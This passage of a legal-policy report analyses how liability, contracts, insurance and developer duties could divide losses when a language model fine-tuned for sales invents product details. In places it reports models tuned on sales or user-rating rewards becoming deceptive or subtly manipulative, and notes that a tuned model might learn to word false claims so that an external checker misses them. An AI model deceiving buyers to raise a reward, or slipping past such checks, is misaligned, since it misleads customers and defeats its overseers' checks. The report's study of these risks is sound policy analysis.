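Hilbert would base each company's share on how specific its intentions were and what it could foresee, and would hold the companies jointly liable where nobody can separate their contributions. The fine-tuner might then owe more than 12%, because choosing the reward is a more specific decision than releasing a general-purpose model.

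Strict liability makes the loss harder to divide because there may be no fault to compare. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Developers in the same chain would be jointly and severally liable and would divide the loss among themselves according to each one's "proximate causal contribution". If a similar rule covered sales pitches, the companies would argue about replay tests instead of carelessness. They would also need a way to scale the results to total 100%, since causal shares can add up to more than that.

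The U.S. Senate's AI LEAD Act is unclear about how to divide the loss. It would make a developer and a deployer that both contributed to the harm "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that each one caused. Joint liability normally means liability for the whole, so a court would have to decide whether each party owed the whole or only its portion. If each owed only its portion, buyers would bear a bankrupt fine-tuner's share, unless the shop had to cover it under the bill's rule for insolvent developers. That rule would apply only if the fine-tuner counted as a developer.

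### What the developers' contracts say

Developers try to settle many of these questions in advance, mostly in their own favour. Under the Llama 3.1 licence, Meta supplies the model "as is", without a warranty, and disclaims liability for lost profits and indirect losses. Users own their modifications and agree to indemnify Meta against third-party claims connected with their use of the model.

Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that disclaims warranties and most liability but doesn't require a general indemnity from users. However, anyone who gives customers a warranty does so on their own responsibility and must protect the model's contributors from resulting claims. If the marketing firm guaranteed that its Qwen-based model would never invent a material, and someone sued Alibaba because of that guarantee, the firm would have to cover Alibaba's costs.

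Hosted services have different terms. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms generally capped liability at what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Both companies promised to defend customers against certain intellectual-property claims, but not against claims of false advertising. OpenAI's customers had to indemnify it against claims arising from the applications they built. Under such a cap, a marketing firm that had spent $2,000 in a year could usually recover no more than $2,000 from the developer, even if the developer's service had caused most of the $52,000 loss.

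Usage policies also ban deception, but some bans depend on intent. Llama 3.1's policy forbids using the model to "intentionally deceive or mislead others". A firm that trained the model with sales as the reward, and never noticed that it was inventing details, could argue that it had complied. Meta could more easily enforce a rule requiring users to check a tuned model's claims against the facts it was given.

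An indemnity is also worth little if the company that gave it can't pay, so the bankrupt fine-tuner's promise is worth almost nothing. If the fine-tuner were solvent, the developer could ask it to pay the developer's $5,200 on top of its own $15,600. The developer might still not get the full $5,200, because American courts often read these clauses narrowly when a company wants indemnity for its own carelessness.

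### What the contracts cannot do

These terms do not bind the buyers, who never agreed to them, so the cap limits only what the marketing firm can recover from the developer. For the injuries it covers, the EU directive explicitly bars companies from using a contract to limit their liability to the injured person. A court may still apply the cap when the marketing firm later asks the developer for contribution.

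The shop's own terms are a bigger obstacle for the buyers, who do have a contract with it. Many retailers' terms require customers to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that AT&T had advertised phones as free and then charged them $30.22 in sales tax. The Supreme Court held that California could not refuse to enforce their arbitration agreement just because it banned class actions. Because the average loss is $2 per deceptive pitch, a similar term would end most claims before anyone discussed how to divide the fault.

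The AI LEAD Act's ban on unreasonable liability limits could void a clause capping liability at one year's fees. The bill would also void terms that rule out a court or procedure. The shop's ban on class actions might still survive, because the bill covers terms "relevant to a covered product", and the covered product is the language model, not the watch case. Indemnities might survive too, since they change who finally pays without reducing what a victim can claim.

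The Trump America AI Act would also make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable, according to Barnes & Thornburg. The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill addresses indemnities more directly, with a rule against "predatory contracts" that force others to indemnify. But the bill covers only catastrophic harm, so it would not help a small marketing firm that had signed such a contract covering sales pitches.

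### Insurers and AI exclusions

Insurance could pay a bankrupt fine-tuner's share, but some insurers have started to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including those that cover professional mistakes. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. Insurers can choose whether to add these clauses, so each company's coverage depends on its own policy.

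The new general liability exclusions would make little difference to the watch-case buyers, because standard policies already exclude claims that goods failed to match their advertised quality. The exclusions matter more for the burned customer and for the candidate whose opponent's model generated a claim that she took $40,000, since general liability policies often cover bodily injury and defamation.

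The marketing firm should first check its professional liability policy, which covers clients' financial losses from bad work. If that policy excludes AI-related claims and the firm goes bankrupt, its $15,600 share of the loss could go unpaid.

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla's policy pays when a model performs worse than initially expected, so it might not cover a tuned model that has invented details at the same rate since its first day. An insurer that measured that rate before selling the policy would give the marketing firm a reason to reduce it.

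The EU directive doesn't require companies to carry insurance. The European Commission has until December 2030 to report on whether product-liability insurance is available, which will be too late to help anyone injured in 2027 by an uninsured firm's model.

### Borrowing from toxic-waste law

Hilbert suggests dividing AI losses the way the United States pays for cleaning up toxic waste under the 1980 Superfund statute. In Hilbert's description, each contributing company is liable for its share and must prove any claim that its share should be smaller. The statute is often harsher than this, because when the pollution forms a single harm, courts generally hold each responsible company liable for the entire clean-up unless it can show a reasonable basis for dividing the cost.

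*Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), which Hilbert cites, involved parties similar to those in the watch case. A pesticide distributor in California had polluted its site and gone out of business. Two railways owned part of the land, and Shell had supplied some of the chemicals. The railways owned 19% of the land, the distributor had leased their part for 45% of its time in operation, and the chemicals found there accounted for roughly two-thirds of the pollution. The trial judge multiplied these figures to get about 6%, then added half as much again for error, setting the railways' share at 9%. The Supreme Court accepted this estimate. It also held that Shell was not liable, because knowing that its customer spilled chemicals was not the same as arranging to dispose of them. These rulings left the government with most of the bill.

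A replay test could give a court better evidence than the judge had in that case. A marketing firm that kept both models could show that its tuning explained 12% of the deceptive pitches. If it had deleted the tuned weights, it could not show this and would remain liable for the whole loss. Fine-tuners would therefore have a reason to preserve evidence against them, an advantage over Hacker and Holweg's voluntary registers, which give them little reason to do so.

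The proposal needs a clear starting point, which Hilbert does not supply. If each of the three companies started with a third of the loss, or $17,333, the shop would have no reason to produce evidence, since its 60% share is much larger. Starting each company with the whole loss, as Superfund usually does, gives all of them a reason to produce evidence.

But putting the same burden of proof on every party would be unfair. The shop may have neither model and no one who could test them, while a large developer could run the tests in a day and prove that its share was small. The shop would then pay for the part of the loss that the others had proved was not theirs. A better rule would put the burden on the companies that control the models and require them to share the results with the shop.

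Liability for pollution is also easier to divide, because a judge can multiply acres by years. If an invented claim needed both the sales prompt and the tuning, there is no natural way to split responsibility between them. And if courts adopted the reasoning on Shell too, a developer that merely knew its customers' models made things up might owe nothing.

Hilbert also mentions two kinds of pooled fund. American vaccine makers pay a tax on each dose into a fund for injured patients, and nuclear operators contribute to a common insurance pool. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury, so claimants can avoid much of the dispute over causation. A levy on the million pitches would have to be 5.2 cents per pitch, probably many times the cost of generating one. A careful shop would pay the same rate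 as a careless one, and handling each claim would cost far more than $2. Such a fund makes more sense for serious injuries, such as the charger customer's burns, where the payment would be large enough to justify the paperwork.

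## Should developers owe duties over how their models are fine-tuned?

Dividing liability by fault, buying insurance and pooling funds are ways to pay for false claims after customers have relied on them. Lawmakers could also give developers duties that apply earlier, when someone fine-tunes a model or deploys the tuned version. OpenAI and Microsoft have already screened customers' fine-tuning jobs voluntarily, but mainly for dangers other than false advertising.

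### What hosted services allow

In early 2024, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as large companies that let customers fine-tune their models or planned to. OpenAI's service later rejected El and Zou's election fine-tuning job, but they found no comparable limit on fine-tuning for sales or social media engagement.

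OpenAI's written rules draw a similar line. A November 2025 copy of its *Usage policies* bans political campaigning outright, but covers dishonest selling only through a general ban on deceit, fraud and scams. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids using the company's services to produce campaign messages at scale, even if a person reviews each one, but allows a campaign to get help with a speech that a person will deliver. Because this restriction depends on scale and automation, it would not cover a speech about the invented maternity-ward vote. The general ban on deceit would, but to enforce it, OpenAI would have to find out that the vote never happened.

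The marketing firm in the watch case could not fine-tune a model through OpenAI today unless it was already a tuning customer. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for programmers, says the company is winding down its tuning platform. In May 2026 OpenAI closed self-serve tuning to organisations that had never used it, and its remaining customers cannot start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Their tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model, which for gpt-4o-mini happens eight days later. Microsoft let customers tune GPT-4o for longer, but only if they had signed up by the end of March 2026.

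Firms that lose access to a hosted service may switch to downloadable models, where no developer can inspect their fine-tuning. Laws that place heavy duties only on hosts could lead more firms to switch.

### Limits in contracts

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers what lawmakers could require of a developer whose customers modify its models. One option is to require the developer to state in the licence which modifications it forbids, and to enforce those prohibitions.

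A rule that customers must check a tuned model's claims would be easy to write. It would also be fairer than a ban on all persuasive training, which would apply to honest advertisers too.

Enforcing the contract is the expensive part. A host can suspend a customer that breaks the terms, but a developer that publishes its model's weights has to discover the breach, identify the firm and sue it, probably in another country and over a sum smaller than its legal fees. Contracts for downloadable models therefore mostly serve to tell honest firms what to do.

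### Screening the training job

A host can also check the training file before fine-tuning starts. Microsoft has done this automatically, failing any job whose data contained harmful content above a set severity. The sample error message in its documentation lists hate, self-harm and violence, so a file of cheerful sales pitches for watch cases would pass.

Catching invented materials requires a different check that compares each pitch with its listing. At half a cent per comparison, screening a file the size of El and Zou's would cost about $5. The host could return the unsupported pitches for correction and accept the rest, so an honest firm would lose little time.

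The check works only if the file includes the listings. It also misses the problem in reinforcement learning, where the model writes new pitches during training. There may be no finished file to read, so the host would have to review the reward instead. Even a clean file doesn't guarantee an honest model, because filtering the data sometimes led to subtler manipulation in the 2024 experiments on user ratings.

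Lawmakers could require hosts to vet the customer as well as the data. Williams and colleagues suggest refusing anyone who has previously modified a model in breach of its obligations, which would need a central register. That may be reasonable for models that could help someone make a weapon, but it seems excessive for sales copy. Hosts can't do any of this screening once someone has downloaded the model.

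### Testing before release

Microsoft's service also tested the tuned model for harmful responses after training, before the customer could deploy it. A host could test for unsupported claims at the same point, and withhold the model or attach a warning if the rate of such claims had risen too far.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can tune a copy for sales and test it, although it cannot test the versions that strangers make later. Tuning a small model is cheap enough to allow trials of several rewards. The developer could then publish the results and leave a safety margin, which Williams and colleagues call a "buffer". For example, a developer that would normally tolerate invented details in 2% of pitches might aim for 1% if its trials showed that sales training doubled the rate. Trials cannot cover every reward that a customer might choose, so a good result would be evidence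 that the developer took care but would not guarantee how another firm's tuned model will behave.

### Warnings

Warning customers is the easiest duty to justify. American product law may already require it for known dangers, and it works for downloadable models as well as hosted ones.

The warning has to be specific, because a marketing firm already knows that "AI can make mistakes." The developer would also need to follow new research and update the warning accordingly.

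A warning will not stop a firm that understands the risk but wants the sales, though it makes it much harder for that firm to claim ignorance later.

### Acting on complaints

A duty to act after notice would require the developer to accept complaints, investigate specific ones within a reasonable time, and correct or withdraw a model that keeps producing false claims. The main cost would be staff to separate real complaints from false ones.

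A host can switch off the customer's model, but a developer that published its weights can only update its warning, contact the fine-tuner and perhaps ask a site that distributes the tuned version to remove it. The developer may never hear of the problem, because the buyer complains to the shop. Williams and colleagues suggest that fine-tuners report incidents to the original developer. The developer's duty would be much more effective if the shop and the marketing firm had to pass complaints on.

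### Safeguards meant to survive tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes without the customer intending it. Lawmakers could require developers to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. This is attractive for downloadable models, because the safeguards would keep working after the developer had lost control of the model.

Williams and colleagues describe stronger safeguards as an active research topic, so a law that required reliable ones now would in practice ban publishing weights. Many safeguards also work by teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, which doesn't prevent deception when the request is harmless, such as describing a watch case. The buyer needed the model to have a lasting habit of leaving out unknown facts, but a novelist tuning the same model would want it to invent details.

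A simpler option is for the host to keep the safeguard outside the model. A separate program could compare each pitch with the listing and hold back unsupported claims. Training the model to sell does not change that program, although the model might learn to phrase made-up claims in ways the program misses.

### The case for developer duties

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes allocating duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. All four criteria give some support for placing duties on developers, and much stronger support when the developer is a host.

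The clearest reason for a duty is control, because a developer that hosts fine-tuning can refuse a job and withdraw a model. The host can also foresee more problems than any one customer. A marketing firm sees only its own tuned model, but a host that had run 500 sales jobs could notice that a particular kind of reward kept producing invented details. Large developers also usually have the staff and equipment to investigate, which many small fine-tuners lack.

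It is fairer to impose duties on a developer that benefits from the fine-tuning. Teichmann compares this idea to the principle that polluters should pay. A company that hosts the model and earns a fee from every pitch profits from the activity that creates the risk. A developer that gives its weights away profits less directly, if at all.

Small fine-tuners would still have duties under Teichmann's approach. A small company that tunes an open model might have to document the model's limits and test it for its narrow intended use, while the original developer deals with faults in the base model. This seems a fair division for the watch case. For harder cases, Teichmann suggests asking which company has control over the problem and the capability to fix it. These could be different companies if the marketing firm controls the reward but only the developer knows how to test the result.

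The strongest practical argument for such duties is that small firms may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. If the marketing firm owns $5,000 and its share of the buyers' losses is $15,600, it can lose only the $5,000, so it has less reason to be careful than a firm that could pay in full. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) discusses a 2005 model by Hay and Spier of products whose users harm other people. If users can pay for all the harm and can see how much the manufacturer invested in safety, making the users liable is enough. If they can't pay, it may be better to make the manufacturer liable for the shortfall. The marketing firm probably meets neither condition, since it can't pay in full and can't see what the developer spent on accuracy.

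### The case against them

The usual defence of developers is that their models have many lawful uses. Grimmelmann and Widder (2024), in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, find this puzzling because it is unclear why a technology's good uses should cancel responsibility for its bad ones. They identify six factors that determine when the defence is persuasive. Their question is fair, since the model's ability to write poetry doesn't help a buyer with the wrong watch case. But generality does affect how burdensome a precaution is, because a change to the base model affects everyone who uses it.

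The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also accepts that liability should generally fall on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm, but denies that this is always the developer. It would rather governments punish harmful use, and give enforcers the money and experts to do it, than regulate development, which it calls "a bank shot".

The firm's example is a user who keeps manipulating a model into producing illegal content, and nobody did anything like that in the watch case. Its two conditions for any new duty of care are more useful. The firm would limit liability to harm the developer could reasonably have anticipated and meaningfully contributed to, and it would avoid duties that are much easier for large companies to meet. A duty to warn about sales training could satisfy both conditions, but a duty to hire outside auditors for every tuning job would probably fail the second.

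Privacy is a better objection to screening. A training file may contain unreleased products, customers' comments or a campaign's private research. Williams and colleagues fear that duties on developers could encourage widespread surveillance, especially if companies had to store conversations for long periods. An automatic check that kept only the error rate would reduce this risk. The customer could instead run the test and send in the result, but a dishonest customer could send a false one.

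Developers of open models cannot carry out most duties over fine-tuning. Teichmann reasons that once a developer has released its weights, some duties become impractical for it and the burden shifts to whoever deploys the model. That is reasonable up to a point, but it would let a developer escape most duties by publishing. Lawmakers can narrow this gap by attaching duties to publication, when the developer can still run its own trials and write a proper warning. A university that releases a small research model should probably have to do less than a company that promotes its model to advertisers.

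The final objection is that the fine-tuner chose the goal. In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Zhang (2026) argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use, when it is "capability reconfiguration", a change to what the model does and the risks it carries. Zhang would base liability on control and judge by an objective standard whether someone should have foreseen a new capability. Zhang also proposes separate liability for data, a duty of care throughout tuning, and duties to disclose risks and keep records. This approach supports holding the marketing firm responsible, because the firm decided what would count as success and could have changed it. But a developer that hosts and runs the training also has some control, so the approach does not excuse every developer.

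### Regulating one company or several

Williams and colleagues expect that lawmakers will need to regulate developers and may later need to regulate some fine-tuners directly. They begin with developers partly because there are so many fine-tuners, more than any regulator could inspect. The Hugging Face website reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many apparently modified from earlier ones. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modifications, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023.

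Under the scheme they sketch, a fine-tuner would have duties only if it had modified an already regulated model and had either knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way or had another reason to believe that the risk had become unacceptable. It would then have to register and show that the risk was under control. The marketing firm would almost certainly fall outside this scheme, which is about dangers on the scale of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their proposals for voluntary guidance and for duties on developers are more relevant to false advertising.

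Williams and colleagues acknowledge that regulating only developers would leave a loophole, because a developer could set up a subsidiary to do training that the law forbids the parent company to do.

Economists decide who should owe a duty by asking who can prevent the harm most cheaply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes this principle from the economist Steven Shavell and warns that if several companies can each reduce the harm, any company the law exempts will do too little to reduce it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports a growing consensus, with caveats, that AI developers can prevent harm most cheaply. However, it does not argue for that view, and its own proposals concern catastrophic accidents.

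In the watch case example, the answer depends on how many products the shop sells. A shop with one product can add "hard plastic" to the listing in a minute. At the same rate, a shop with 100,000 products would need about 1,700 hours, which would cost roughly $33,000 at $20 an hour. It would then be much cheaper for the marketing firm to penalise unsupported details during training.

Each company needs its own reason to act because the two precautions only partly overlap. If either fully replaced the other, the law could require only the cheaper one. A penalty in training cannot correct a listing that already names the wrong material, and a complete listing does not stop a model from inventing a warranty. The developer's warning serves a different purpose, since it may persuade the firm to use a penalty.

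De Chiara and colleagues analyse a similar problem between a developer and a professional who relies on its AI. The professional can pay to check an answer, while the developer can spend money on accuracy that the professional cannot observe. Making the professional liable gives the right incentive to check, but leaves the developer no reason to invest in accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the professional liable is preferable only if it leads to very valuable checks. Once the AI is accurate enough, those checks are no longer worth their cost, and it is better to make the developer liable.

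The shop's check would stay valuable for longer than this suggests. However accurate a model becomes, it cannot reliably state what a case is made of if the listing does not say. The most the developer can do is make the model leave the material out. De Chiara and colleagues also find that a better model can make matters worse for a time, because people stop checking it while checks are still worthwhile. They consider a mixed rule under which the developer is liable only if the user did its own checks. That rule would suit a shop that logged its checks.

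### When a rule for fine-tuners backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari show how a rule that applies only to fine-tuners can reduce safety in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In the simplest version of their model, the developer first brings a product to some level of safety, the fine-tuner then adds more, and the two share revenue that rises with the final level.

Suppose each company earns $1 million for every point of final safety, and the cost of adding points rises with the square of the number added:

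profit in millions = final safety − ½ × (points the company adds)².

With no rule, each company adds points until the next one would cost more than it earns, so each stops at one point. The table compares this with two kinds of regulation.

| Rule | Developer adds | Fine-tuner adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | $1.50m | $1.50m |
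| Fine-tuner must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | $1.80m | $0.18m |
| Developer must reach 1.2, fine-tuner 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | $1.68m | $1.68m |

In the second row, the developer knows that the fine-tuner must reach 1.8 whatever happens, so it spends nothing and leaves all the work to the fine-tuner. The product ends up less safe than with no rule. Suitable rules for both companies prevent this, and they also make both richer because each can count on the other to do its part.

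This is a good argument against regulating small fine-tuners alone, but its assumptions may not hold for sales pitches. It assumes that revenue rises with safety, but a false claim about what a watch case is made of may help to sell it. The fine-tuner in this version can only add safety, but tuning for sales can make a model less truthful. Such regulation also backfires only if the developer would otherwise have spent something on safety, and a developer that had never considered sales training would have nothing to cut.

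### What a test costs and what it saves

American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge to decide whether a company was careless. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner who skips a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss.

Developers can check whether fine-tuning has made a model more deceptive by comparing it with its base model. Reliably detecting the 14% rise in deceptive pitches in El and Zou's sales test takes about 73,000 outputs in total, which would cost about $365 at half a cent each to generate and grade. The same rise adds 3,200 deceptive pitches per million, and if each costs buyers $2 on average, they lose an extra $6,400. On these figures, a developer who skips the test looks careless.

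The comparison overstates the test's value, because the test only measures the problem. It would detect the rise in falsehoods about 80% of the time. If the firm then retrained the model and removed half of the added falsehoods, buyers would save an expected 0.8 × 0.5 × $6,400, or $2,560, before the cost of retraining. For a million pitches, that is seven times the test's price of $365. For 10,000 pitches, the expected saving is only about $26, and it would take roughly 143,000 pitches for the saving to match the test's price.

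The size of the effect matters even more. Detecting Qwen's larger rise in misrepresentation would take about 13,400 outputs and cost $67, and that rise would add $10,400 of losses per million pitches. If Llama's true rise were a quarter of the measured one, the test would need about 1.1 million outputs and cost $5,600, while the added loss would be $1,600 per million pitches. A law should therefore specify how large an increase the test has to detect, because a duty to find any increase would waste money.

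Checking every pitch before publication may be a better precaution than comparing the models. At half a cent each, a million checks would cost $5,000. If they caught 80% of the 26,000 deceptive pitches, they would save buyers $41,600. If they also wrongly flagged 1% of the honest pitches, paying an employee $20 an hour to spend a minute on each flagged pitch, deceptive or honest, would add about $10,000. The total cost of about $15,000 is still well below the saving, and a small shop gets the same value per pitch as a large one.

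A court may not accept this arithmetic in a negligence case if the law does not let buyers recover purely financial losses, but a lawmaker writing a new duty is not bound by that limit.

### Who should run the test

The marketing firm should run the comparison when it tunes a downloaded model. It has the listings and both versions of the model, it chose the reward, and it can spread the cost over every shop that uses the model. The comparison would make no sense for a single shop, but a firm with 100 clients that each publish 10,000 pitches can spread the cost over a million pitches.

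A developer that hosts the tuning should run the test automatically and add the $365 to the bill. It has both the original and the tuned model, it can use the listings in the customer's file, and Microsoft's practice shows that testing at this stage is workable. The marketing firm doesn't need to repeat the test. The shop should ask for the result before it pays, and whoever operates the model should check the individual pitches.

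The firm would be grading its own model and might do so too leniently. It could keep the 73,000 outputs, which take up very little storage, so that a regulator or an opponent in court could grade them again.

Liability alone may not persuade the firm to do any of this. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models businesses that pay the full cost of checking an AI system but bear only a fraction *ϑ* of the harm when it fails. Each business checks only up to the point where

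cost of a little more checking = *ϑ* × harm that it would prevent.

A marketing firm with 30% of the fault would bear $1,920 of the added $6,400, so the $365 test would be worth buying if it prevented the whole loss. But few people sue over a few dollars. If only one loss in ten led to a successful claim, the firm would expect to pay $192, which is less than the test costs, and would have no financial reason to buy it. A direct duty, with a penalty that does not depend on buyers making claims, would give the firm that reason.

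### Protecting developers who look for problems

Any duty to test makes a company produce evidence that can be used against it. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, warns that the prospect of lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He thinks changes to liability rules cannot fully solve this. He wants regulation that applies before harm occurs, with a government body or neutral experts ensuring that developers investigate the risks properly.

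Under one of his proposals for the courts, an injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless if the model behaved much like a person committing a serious wrong, or clearly defied legitimate expectations of safe performance. A developer that had avoided running tests would then at least gain less from having no incriminating results. Inventing the material of a watch case may not be serious enough to qualify, but falsely claiming that a charger switches itself off might be.

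Andreessen Horowitz has a similar worry but proposes a remedy more favourable to its industry. Developers would not face greater liability for trying to anticipate harmful uses, and if they promptly reported their model's failures to an agency such as the FTC, those reports would be protected. A version of this could work for fine-tuning. A host that tested a model, told the customer about a rise in false claims and offered a correction should not be worse off in court than a host that never tested. The protection should end if the host sees the test results and keeps serving the model unchanged.
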